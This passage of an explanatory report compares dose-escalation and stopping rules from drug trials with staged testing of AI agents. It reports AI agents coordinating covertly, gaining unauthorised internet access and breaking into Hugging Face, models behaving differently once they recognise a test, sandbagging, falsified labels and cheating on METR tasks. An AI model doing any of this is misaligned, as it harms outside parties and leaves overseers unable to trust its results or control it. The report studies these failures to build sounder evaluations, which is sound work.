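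SafeOpt needs a starting set of settings known to be safe and a limit on how steeply safety can change, called a Lipschitz constant, L. In terms of harm rates, the limit means that two settings a distance d apart can differ in their rates by at most L × d. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, and calculate upper bounds on the harm rates.
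2. Certify each setting x′ for which some safe setting x satisfies: upper bound at x + L × distance from x to x′ ≤ tolerable rate.
3. Among the certified settings that might be the best or might allow more settings to be certified, test the most uncertain one.

Suppose the tolerable harm rate is 25%, and each extra hour of unsupervised work can add at most five percentage points to the harm rate. If the upper bound on the harm rate at two hours is 10%, the algorithm can certify every longer setting up to five hours without testing it, because 10 + 3 × 5 = 25.

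*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves by induction that this process is safe. The starting settings are safe by assumption, and each later one is safe because the limit on steepness ties it to a setting already known to be safe. The proof requires the bounds to hold for all settings at all times, which is why SafeOpt needs time-uniform bounds. If the probability that they all hold is at least 1 − δ, then the probability that every tested setting is safe is also at least 1 − δ.

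A sudden jump in the harm rate makes the certificate false. If the agent needs four hours to complete a break-in, the true harm rate might rise from 8% just below four hours to 45% just above. SafeOpt would still certify five hours. Choosing a larger L doesn't help, because no finite limit on steepness allows a sudden jump on a continuous scale. On a scale with separate steps, such as permissions, a jump from 3% to 45% requires an L of at least 42 percentage points per step. With a tolerable rate of 25%, the algorithm could then never certify the next step, even from a level with no harm.

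Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that the guarantee often fails for a more basic reason. Valid bounds require a known limit on the unknown curve's RKHS norm, which measures the size and irregularity of the whole curve, and engineers can rarely derive such a limit from what they know. As far as the researchers knew, every implementation had used rules of thumb for the bounds instead, so the theorem no longer applied. They offer one version of the method with valid bounds and another, LoSBO, whose safety guarantee doesn't need the norm. LoSBO still needs the limit on steepness, so it doesn't solve the problem of jumps.

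### The SAFE-T trial design

SafeOpt works with continuous measurements, but a dose-finding trial usually records only whether each patient had a toxic reaction. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) adapt SafeOpt to such trials in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*. Their design, SAFE-T, fits separate but linked curves for different groups of patients, such as women and men, and doesn't assume that toxicity always rises with dose.

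The first N₀ participants get the lowest dose, which the investigators presume to be safe. After that, each group can receive any dose it has already tried or the next one up, provided that the dose meets this condition:

estimate + ν × uncertainty ≤ toxicity limit

ν = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/(N − N₀))

The estimate and the limit are on a transformed scale, N is the total number of participants, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula divides the total permitted chance of error, δ, equally among the participants after the starting group. With 51 participants, three of them in the starting group, and δ = 5%, each later dose gets about a 0.1% chance of error and ν is about 3.1. This protects against the added chance of error from repeated looks at the data in a trial of fixed size. Researchers explore higher doses early in the trial, then look for the most effective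 dose among those that meet the condition.

Chien and colleagues prove that, if the trial doesn't stop early, every allocated dose is safe with a probability of about 1 − δ. Their proof assumes that the true toxicity curves come from the prior distribution that SAFE-T uses, and that a normal approximation is accurate. The prior replaces SafeOpt's fixed limit on steepness with an assumption about which curves are plausible. If the prior makes sharp jumps very unlikely, SAFE-T will understate the uncertainty about an untested dose beyond such a jump.

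The theorem assumes that the true curves are drawn from SAFE-T's prior. The researchers did not draw them that way in the simulations, so the theorem did not apply, and it might not apply to a real drug either. In 16 of 18 scenarios, SAFE-T had the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best rival. The 3+3 rule was safer in some of them, but it was generally poor at finding the right dose. In a further test with a continuous range of doses, SAFE-T gave unsafe doses to 24% of one patient group in one scenario, and to 21% and 26% of the two groups in another. If the theorem had applied with δ = 5%, those averages could not have exceeded about 5%.

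### Which guarantees an AI evaluation can use

| Guarantee | Type of claim | Main assumption | Can an AI evaluation meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Theorem for some designs, or a rule added to any design | The evaluator follows the rule, and any overdose cap doesn't rise after a harm event | Yes |
| Consistency of continual reassessment | Theorem | The guesses are close enough to the true rates, and runs are unlimited | The evaluator can't check this beforehand, and a jump can break it |
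| Consistency from testing both neighbouring levels | Theorem | Rates rise with level, and the evaluator can keep testing above the target | Yes for ordered levels and harmless precursor events, but not if the higher level could cause serious harm |
| Cap on the probability of overdose | Holds only if the model is right | The curve and prior are realistic | Rarely, because evaluators have little basis for a prior on a new model |
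| Upper bound of about 3/n | Theorem | Runs are independent and resemble real use, and their number is fixed | Partly: automated runs are cheap, but real users and attackers may behave differently |
| Time-uniform bound | Theorem | An unsafe model's chance of harm stays at or above the limit during the test | Yes for the tested tasks, unless the model behaves more safely under test |
| Safety of SafeOpt | Theorem | A safe start, valid bounds and a known limit on steepness | Possibly for time or tokens, but not for permissions that can cause a jump |
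| Safety of SAFE-T | Holds only if the model is right | A safe lowest level and true curves that match the prior | Not with present knowledge of how harm rates change between levels |
| High accuracy and few harm events | Simulation result | The true rates resemble the simulated ones | Partly: evaluators can simulate many cases, including jumps, but may miss the real one |

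## Waiting for late harm and stopping on a warning

The guarantees in the last section all depend on counting a run without a harm event as a clean result. This is correct only if any harm has had time to appear and someone would have noticed it (premise 4). Even an accurate count of harm events protects nobody unless someone stops the test when harm appears (premise 5). Two drug trials, in 1993 and 2016, and OpenAI's incident of July 2026 tested both premises.

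### The 1993 fialuridine trial

Fialuridine was a promising antiviral drug for chronic hepatitis B, a lasting liver infection. In March 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial in which patients were to take it for six months. In their previous trial, 24 patients had taken it for 28 days with only mild side effects.

The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) reports that side effects in the new trial's 15 patients were mild for eight weeks, while the amount of virus in their blood fell steeply. After the ninth week the side effects grew worse, and three patients stopped taking the drug. On 25 June, about 13 weeks into the trial, one of those three went into shock with a failing liver, although he had taken no fialuridine for 17 days. The doctors halted the trial the next day, but six more patients became severely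 ill over the following weeks. Five of the seven died, the last on 31 August, and two survived after liver transplants.

All seven were among the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months. Those ten had started within a month of each other, because the doctors already knew them from the earlier trial. Starting them so close together skipped what the Institute of Medicine calls the usual delay for observing toxicity, so by the time the first patient collapsed, the others had already taken a dangerous amount. The remaining five started in June and took the drug for less than four weeks. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Peltz and Glenn report no evidence of toxicity in those five.

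The doctors had met on 22 June to discuss the growing side effects. They decided to continue for another week because the virus had become undetectable in six of the first ten patients. That decision probably mattered much less than the rapid enrolment, because it added four days of treatment to a course of two to three months, and patients who had already stopped the drug died anyway.

#### Why the doctors explained earlier signs away

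A rise in liver enzymes in the blood usually means liver damage, but in hepatitis B it can also be a good sign, because enzymes often rise for a while when the immune system clears the virus. In the 28-day trial, eight of the nine patients whose virus became undetectable had such a rise, and their enzymes then returned to normal or nearly so. The investigators, the drug's sponsors and the FDA therefore agreed, after intense discussion, not to make enzyme rises a reason for reducing the dose.

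The investigators also knew of eight deaths among patients from earlier trials of fialuridine and a closely related drug. Most of those patients had HIV, and some were taking other drugs that could have caused the same damage. The hardest death to explain was a 59-year-old man's. He finished the 28-day course, then had gallbladder surgery, and died four months after the course ended. The Institute of Medicine now considers him the first unequivocal victim of fialuridine. The investigators had suspected a link and told later patients about it in person. They also halted the 1993 trial so quickly because they remembered his case.

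According to the Institute of Medicine, an FDA task force criticised the investigators for judging each of these events separately and never stating how many deaths to expect without the drug. Because the harm came late, they had also tended to blame more recent causes. The task force proposed an analysis that assumes the drug caused every adverse event. On that basis, it found that liver enzymes had more than tripled in 24 of 79 earlier patients.

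The Institute of Medicine objected that very ill patients often get worse for other reasons, so this worst-case analysis would rule out many useful drugs. It also noted that enzymes had risen very little in the patients who died. Stopping the drug because of the earlier enzyme rises would have been the right decision for the wrong reason. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reported that an NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident". The FDA, however, formally warned the investigators that they had broken reporting and protocol requirements.

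The Institute of Medicine's argument about the enzymes is persuasive, but the enzymes were only part of the task force's case. Analysing the deaths together might have revealed the danger earlier. A staggered start would have reduced the number of people poisoned even if nobody had recognised any early signs.

### Sentinel dosing

Sentinel dosing means giving a new dose to one or two subjects and waiting before giving it to the rest of the cohort. It works best against harm that is common and quick, such as the reactions to TGN1412.

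Let p be the true rate of harm, s the share of that harm that shows during the wait, and k the number of sentinels:

chance that at least one sentinel shows harm = 1 − (1 − p × s)ᵏ

If 30% of subjects are harmed and all of them show it during the wait, one sentinel reveals the danger 30% of the time and two reveal it 51% of the time. If only half of the harmed subjects show it by then, the chances fall to 15% and 28%. With a drug like fialuridine and a wait of one day, the chances are close to zero.

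The sentinel therefore has to stay ahead of the others for as long as the harm takes to appear, which can make a trial very slow. The fialuridine investigators planned to enrol 24 patients. If they had treated them in cohorts of three and waited the full six months of treatment between cohorts, the trial would have taken four years.

### Giving partial weight to unfinished observations

In 2000, Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell proposed a way to keep enrolling subjects while earlier ones are still under observation. Their time-to-event continual reassessment method adapts the model-based design described earlier, in which one exponent, a, adjusts the investigators' guesses for every level. A subject who has had no harm event so far counts as a fraction of a clean result:

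weight w = time observed so far ÷ observation window

A subject who completes the window without harm has a weight of 1, and one who has just started has a weight of 0. In the probability of the results, each subject at level i contributes one of two factors:

harm event: (guess for level i)ᵃ

no harm event so far: 1 − w × (guess for level i)ᵃ

A subject who has a harm event counts fully from that moment.

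Take the five guesses from the earlier example (5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%) and the same target of 25%. Suppose that six subjects have received level 2. One has had a harm event, two have completed the window without one, and three are a third of the way through without one. If q is the estimated rate at level 2, the probability of these results is, apart from a constant:

q × (1 − q)² × (1 − q/3)³

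This is highest at q ≈ 26%. The table compares that answer with two cruder ways of handling the three unfinished subjects.

| How the three unfinished subjects count | Estimated rate at level 2 | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 33% | 1 |
| As a third of a clean result each | 26% | 2 |
| As full clean results | 17% | 3 |

Results from the same six subjects can thus lead investigators to move the trial to a lower level, keep it at the current one or move it to a higher one. The dangerous mistake is to count subjects still under observation as unharmed, and a hurried investigator can easily make it.

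Partial weights also save time. If one of the 24 planned patients had started every two weeks, the last would have started after 46 weeks and finished after 72 weeks instead of four years.

The simple weights assume that harm is equally likely to appear at any point in the window, which was far from true of fialuridine. After eight weeks of a 26-week window, each patient would have had a weight of 0.31, so ten patients without a severe event would have counted as about three clean results. But they provided almost no evidence that the drug was safe, because the severe harm came later. Statisticians can choose weights that stay low until the risky period begins, but only if they know when that is.

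The method doesn't limit how many people are exposed before the first warning. That number is roughly the rate at which new subjects start, multiplied by the time harm takes to appear. With one new subject a week and a delay of 13 weeks, about 13 people will have started by the time the first falls ill. Investigators can limit this number directly by capping how many subjects are under observation at once.

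The same weighting applies to AI tests in which misuse takes time to discover. Suppose that 3,000 users have caused no known harm, but each has had access for only a quarter of the observation window. They count as about 750 fully observed users, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.4%, not 0.1%. This assumes that harm appears evenly over the window and that the developer would find out about it.

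### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474, a drug it hoped would treat pain. The drug blocked an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Biotrial, a French company that runs trials for drug developers, tested it in healthy volunteers in Rennes from July 2015.

France's medicines agency, ANSM, set up a committee of experts to examine the trial. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) describes a cautious start. The first dose was 0.25 mg, about a four-hundredth of the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. Single doses then rose in eight steps to 100 mg. Each cohort had six volunteers on the drug and two on a placebo, with one from each of these groups acting as a sentinel.

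In the second part of the trial, volunteers took the drug daily for ten days. The planned doses were 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 mg, and this part had no sentinels. Nothing serious happened up to 20 mg. On 6 January 2016, six volunteers started on 50 mg. This was two and a half times the previous dose, whereas each earlier step in this part had doubled the dose. Increases usually get smaller near the top of the range.

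Results from the earlier volunteers were also a reason to stop at a much lower dose. Animal studies had suggested that blocking the enzyme completely in people would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg blocked almost all of it in the volunteers. Higher doses could add little to the intended effect but could still act on other targets in the body. ANSM's experts thought Bial should have revised its dose plan once it had those results.

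#### The first admission and the sixth dose

On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one volunteer went into hospital. At 8 o'clock the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five volunteers on the drug their sixth dose.

Two inspectors from the French government's social affairs inspectorate found that Biotrial had not asked the hospital how the volunteer was before giving the next dose, more than ten hours after his admission (D'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquete sur des incidents graves*). His condition had worsened early that morning, and a telephone call would have revealed it. Bial and Biotrial suspended dosing that afternoon.

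The first volunteer suffered brain death and died on 17 January. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left hospital. The sixth had no symptoms. Nobody can tell how much harm the last dose did, because five doses had been enough to kill the first man.

The two official accounts differ on whether Biotrial suspected the drug. ANSM's experts inferred that it had not, because it continued dosing. The inspectors report that Biotrial recognised a possible link when the man went into hospital. If the inspectors are right, the failure was procedural, because Biotrial suspected the drug but had no rule requiring it to pause dosing.

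#### What the inquiries found

D'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failings:

- Biotrial continued dosing without finding out how the first volunteer was.
- It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still consented.
- It and Bial did not formally report the events to the regulator until 14 January, three days after suspending the drug.

The inspectors also concluded that the protocol broke no regulation but did not protect the volunteers well enough. Its main stopping rule applied when at least half of a cohort had severe side effects. According to the inspectors, that rule only suspended the move to a higher dose, and the protocol did not specify when to stop dosing the current cohort. ANSM's experts, however, describe the same threshold as a reason to stop the whole trial.

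On either reading, the threshold was far too high. Half of a cohort of eight is four people, but two of the eight received a placebo, so four of the six on the drug would have had to suffer severe side effects. If the drug caused such effects in half of those who took it, the rule would have triggered only 34% of the time, and if it caused them in 30%, 7% of the time.

In July 2017 the European Medicines Agency adopted the *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a revision of its 2007 guidance. It covers the use of sentinels when volunteers take repeated doses, and the highest dose a trial may reach. The agency's summary of the changes, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017), also lists criteria for stopping a study, continuous review of new data, and rules for moving to the next dose. These changes address the main gaps in the Rennes trial.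 But a sentinel would have helped there only by starting at least five days before the other volunteers, because the first severe symptoms took that long to appear.

### OpenAI's warnings and decisions in July 2026

The table gives the main warnings and decisions around the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Decision |
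|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared service, and saw unauthorised internet access | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI shut down the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
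| 7 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and added new restrictions | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer that might be affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to investigate |
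| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June signals as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the intrusion and 23 days before OpenAI stopped the tests.

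The 5 July decision was better but incomplete. OpenAI treated the event as a security fault in one service and repaired that fault. The leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that agents were using the service to communicate, or what this meant, although a team at the company had seen signs of it in May. The repair therefore left the agents' behaviour unchanged, and they were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

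The break-in also shows that a test can appear harmless for days after harm has occurred. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until about a week later. An evaluator who checked the results on 14 July would have recorded no harm event. For AI, the observation window has to cover the time needed for harm both to occur and to be noticed.

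OpenAI asked METR and a second research organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but limited it to 7–13 July. Their review therefore does not cover the decision of 27 June or the shutdown of 5 July. The only detailed account of those events comes from OpenAI, which made the decisions.

### How far the comparison with Rennes holds

In both cases, the people in charge had a warning and let the test continue while they were unsure what the warning meant. They also lacked information that others nearby already had, the hospital in Rennes in one case and an internal team at OpenAI in the other. Both tests also gave many subjects the same exposure at once. By Forlini's account, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

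Biotrial had one night to react between the first admission and the next dose, while OpenAI had weeks. The delay in Rennes was partly biological, since the first volunteer became seriously ill only after five days of treatment. The OpenAI agents' actions left traces immediately, and better monitoring could have caught them. Both premises failed in Rennes, whereas OpenAI mainly failed to notice harm and act on warnings.

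The cases also differ in what those harmed had agreed to. The volunteers in Rennes had agreed to take a risk, though not to take another dose without being told about the first casualty, while Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk.

Stopping also has different effects in drug trials and agent tests. A drug stays active in the body after the last dose, and fialuridine killed people weeks after they stopped taking it. Ending a test stops an agent almost at once, but the changes the agent made remain. On 19 July, agents in a separate run used material that earlier agents had left behind. An evaluator who restarts with a fresh copy of the model therefore needs a fresh environment too.

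Patients in a trial also respond separately, while these agents shared what they learned. A single agent would have been a poor sentinel because its behaviour would not have shown what hundreds could do together. An evaluator should treat the number of agents that can communicate as a separate exposure level and raise it in steps.

### What a stopping rule must fix in advance

#### The triggering event

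The stopping rule should name events that anyone can recognise before knowing their cause. In Rennes, a single unexplained hospital admission would have been enough to stop the trial. In an AI test, the event could be any unauthorised contact with a system outside the test, whether or not it does damage. Waiting until the cause is clear gives people time to explain the event away, as they did with the early deaths after fialuridine.

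Where some harm is likely anyway, the stopping rule must also state how much to expect. In one early trial, four patients took a second course of fialuridine, and three of them died within six months. If each had a 20% chance of dying in that time without the drug, the chance of three or more deaths was only about 3%. If each had a 50% chance, it was 31%, which would be no cause for alarm. The investigators had not stated an expected death rate to compare the deaths with, and at the time they knew of only two of the three. Even the 3% figure overstates the evidence, because it comes from singling out the retreated patients after the fact.

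A sensitive trigger causes false alarms. If each of 24 subjects has a 1% chance of falling seriously ill during a trial for unrelated reasons, a rule that pauses the trial after any serious illness has a 21% chance of causing at least one needless pause. This is tolerable if pauses are short. Pausing first also answers much of the Institute of Medicine's objection to worst-case analysis, because investigators can assume the worst when deciding whether to pause, then weigh the evidence before abandoning a drug.

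#### Who decides

In Rennes, the investigators and the sponsor decided jointly whether to raise the dose, but nobody was responsible for finding out about a sick volunteer before the next dose. At NIH, the doctors who decided on 22 June to continue had also seen the drug work. At OpenAI, on-call staff had to make the decision on 27 June.

Different people should decide when to stop a test and when to restart it. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a test, because a mistaken stop is usually easy to reverse. Restarting should require approval from someone who has all the earlier warnings and no stake in finishing on time. One person should also be responsible for collecting those warnings, or each group will judge only its own part of the evidence.

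#### The default while the facts are unclear

Pausing is the better choice when:

chance that the warning is real > cost of pausing ÷ harm that pausing would prevent

If a further dose to someone already in danger is a thousand times as bad as a missed dose, staff should pause whenever the chance of a link between the drug and a volunteer's illness exceeds 1 in 1,000. Biotrial could not have ruled out a chance that small on the morning of 11 January, so it should have withheld the dose by default until someone had evidence against a link.

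Deciding whether to stop was harder in the fialuridine trial than it is in most tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Stopping the drug could have let the virus return in patients who were responding well, whereas pausing most AI tests only delays the results.

The default should also cover those already exposed. D'Autume and Duhamel criticised Biotrial for not monitoring the remaining volunteers more closely after it suspended the drug. The equivalent in an AI test is to search for systems the agents have already reached, since stopping the agents does not reveal or repair the damage.

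#### The evidence needed to resume

After the death in Rennes, the FDA put trials of other FAAH inhibitors on hold. One trial, for social anxiety, was paused from January to December 2016, according to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency eventually concluded that BIA 10-2474 had caused harm by acting on targets other than FAAH, so the danger was specific to that drug. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm.

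Regulators thus had both an explanation and a record of safe use. The record alone would have been limited evidence, since the rate of harm could still be as high as 1% even if none of 300 people were harmed. Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks. Many of the paused trials were never completed, according to *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*, although some drugs of this class also worked poorly.

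OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after a two-day pause, when it could explain the technical fault but not the agents' behaviour. Its timeline lists three attempts to reach outside addresses after the repair, all of which failed. OpenAI does not claim to have relied on these failures, and it would have been wrong to do so. After three failures, the chance that an attempt succeeds could still be as high as 63%, the same upper bound as for the risk of toxicity after three patients show none under the 3+3 rule. Agents that learn from their failures can also do better on the fourth attempt.

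A restart rule should require an explanation that covers all the warnings, a test in which the repaired setup withstands varied and determined attempts to break it, and a return at a lower exposure level than before. If investigators cannot find the cause, the last two requirements have to be stricter.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI announced new procedures in its August report, while some of its model work, including the release of Astra, was on hold. It has extended automated monitoring of reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour.

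The most important change is that OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds, which would protect against a missed call as well as a poor decision.

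OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it with full knowledge of what the agents had done, so it is much weaker evidence about how the monitoring would handle behaviour nobody has seen before.

In August, OpenAI was still developing its rules for which events should trigger a response. It planned to define levels of severity for behaviour such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level. It also planned to specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

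The evidence needed for a restart is the least developed part. OpenAI decides separately for each kind of work whether to resume, and its requirements of restricted environments, monitoring and review all concern the model's surroundings. It does not specify a test result that the model must achieve, or a number of clean runs, before work resumes.

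## Models and attackers that adapt to the test

Clean runs are evidence of how a model will behave later only if it behaves the same way outside the test (premise 6). Dose-finding designs assume this kind of consistency and treat patients as independent draws from one population. These assumptions can fail in AI evaluations because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, attackers search for the weakest point instead of finding it by chance, and copies of one model share its faults.

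### Recognising a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked them which were tests. A question that works well on one model can fail on another, so the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family.

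Those scores measure what a model can do when asked. To find out whether a model considers unprompted that it might be in a test, researchers mostly search its written reasoning. This gives only a minimum, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from Astra, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the share was 50.6%. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

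Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its test runs and never causes harm in those. Then:

harm rate in unrecognised runs = recorded harm rate ÷ (1 − a)

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it had recognised half of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the rest would be 0.34%. If it had recognised 99% of them, the rate in the rest would be 17%. Nobody knows the true share, because models can recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, citing the model's awareness of being tested and the three days it had for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because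 the model so often remarked on being tested.

### Which way awareness pushes the results

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

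By contrast, one of Anthropic's models behaved much better when told that it was in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as its existence, which may explain why it had an effect that Hsu and Arnesen did not see. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

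A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it recognizes that the environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI is still investigating this.

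Developers have so far published more about how often models notice tests than about how noticing changes their behavior. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test appeared to affect a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous. Without knowing this, an evaluator can't tell whether to raise or lower the recorded harm rate.

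One remedy is to build the test from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had Astra produce that turn with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model tried to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose wrongly 42.6% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness, at least, doesn't explain the improvement.

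### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags makes itself look less capable than it is, so an escalation rule would send it to a higher level on false evidence. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigation. A second team had to find the two sandbaggers.

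The investigators had 160 hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one sandbagger. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

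The investigators could rarely tell which models were sandbagging, but they could restore a sandbagger's full performance by training it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That matters little to an evaluator who only needs to know how capable the model is, and Taylor and colleagues recommend the training as a short-term precaution.

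The result is limited because passwords may be easier to train away than a strategy a model has worked out for itself, and because both sandbaggers came from one older open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Examples from other tasks didn't work, so the evaluator needs a correct answer to the kind of task being tested. For the most dangerous abilities, such an answer may not exist or may be unsafe to write down.

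There is little evidence yet that leading models sandbag of their own accord in dangerous-capability tests, but they are becoming able to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform in tests undetected.

### Elicitation gaps

A model can unintentionally score below its ability because the result of a capability test also depends on the evaluator's effort, and an attacker may put in more. If an agent fails 300 times in a row, the evaluator can bound its success rate at 1%, but only for the prompts, tools and agent software used. The model's true capability is therefore at or above the measured level, and more runs of the same kind can't show how large the gap is.

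The AI Security Institute recommends treating elicitation as an experiment with its own protocol. Its checklist asks researchers to:

- set a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance and run a pilot study;
- keep test answers from leaking into the material used to improve the agent;
- look for gross failures, such as an agent that misuses its tools, and fix them;
- try the prompting techniques that might improve performance until none are left;
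- report the attempts that failed as well as those that worked.

The institute also relates elicitation effort to the attacker's resources. A lone amateur may only be able to write better prompts, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model that check one another's work. To learn what each could achieve, an evaluator has to test the model with both levels of effort.

Improving elicitation partway through an escalation also makes the results harder to interpret. If the evaluator finds a better prompt at level 4, a rise in successes could come from the higher exposure or from the prompt, and the clean results at levels 1 to 3 no longer show how the model behaves under the best available elicitation. The evaluator should repeat the lower levels with the new prompt before going on. This is usually practical because those levels take the fewest resources and are the safest to run.

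### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the number of hours a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

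| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably hides ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a figure far beyond the range the tasks can measure. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

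The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. If each level of a staged design doubled the length of task that an agent may attempt, the choice of scoring could move GPT-5.6 Sol by four levels. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

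An evaluator can count cheating as a separate precursor event with its own limit, rather than forcing it into a capability score. Evaluators would need to interpret a fall in that count carefully. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to evade detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misconduct partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it.

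### Copies that share their faults

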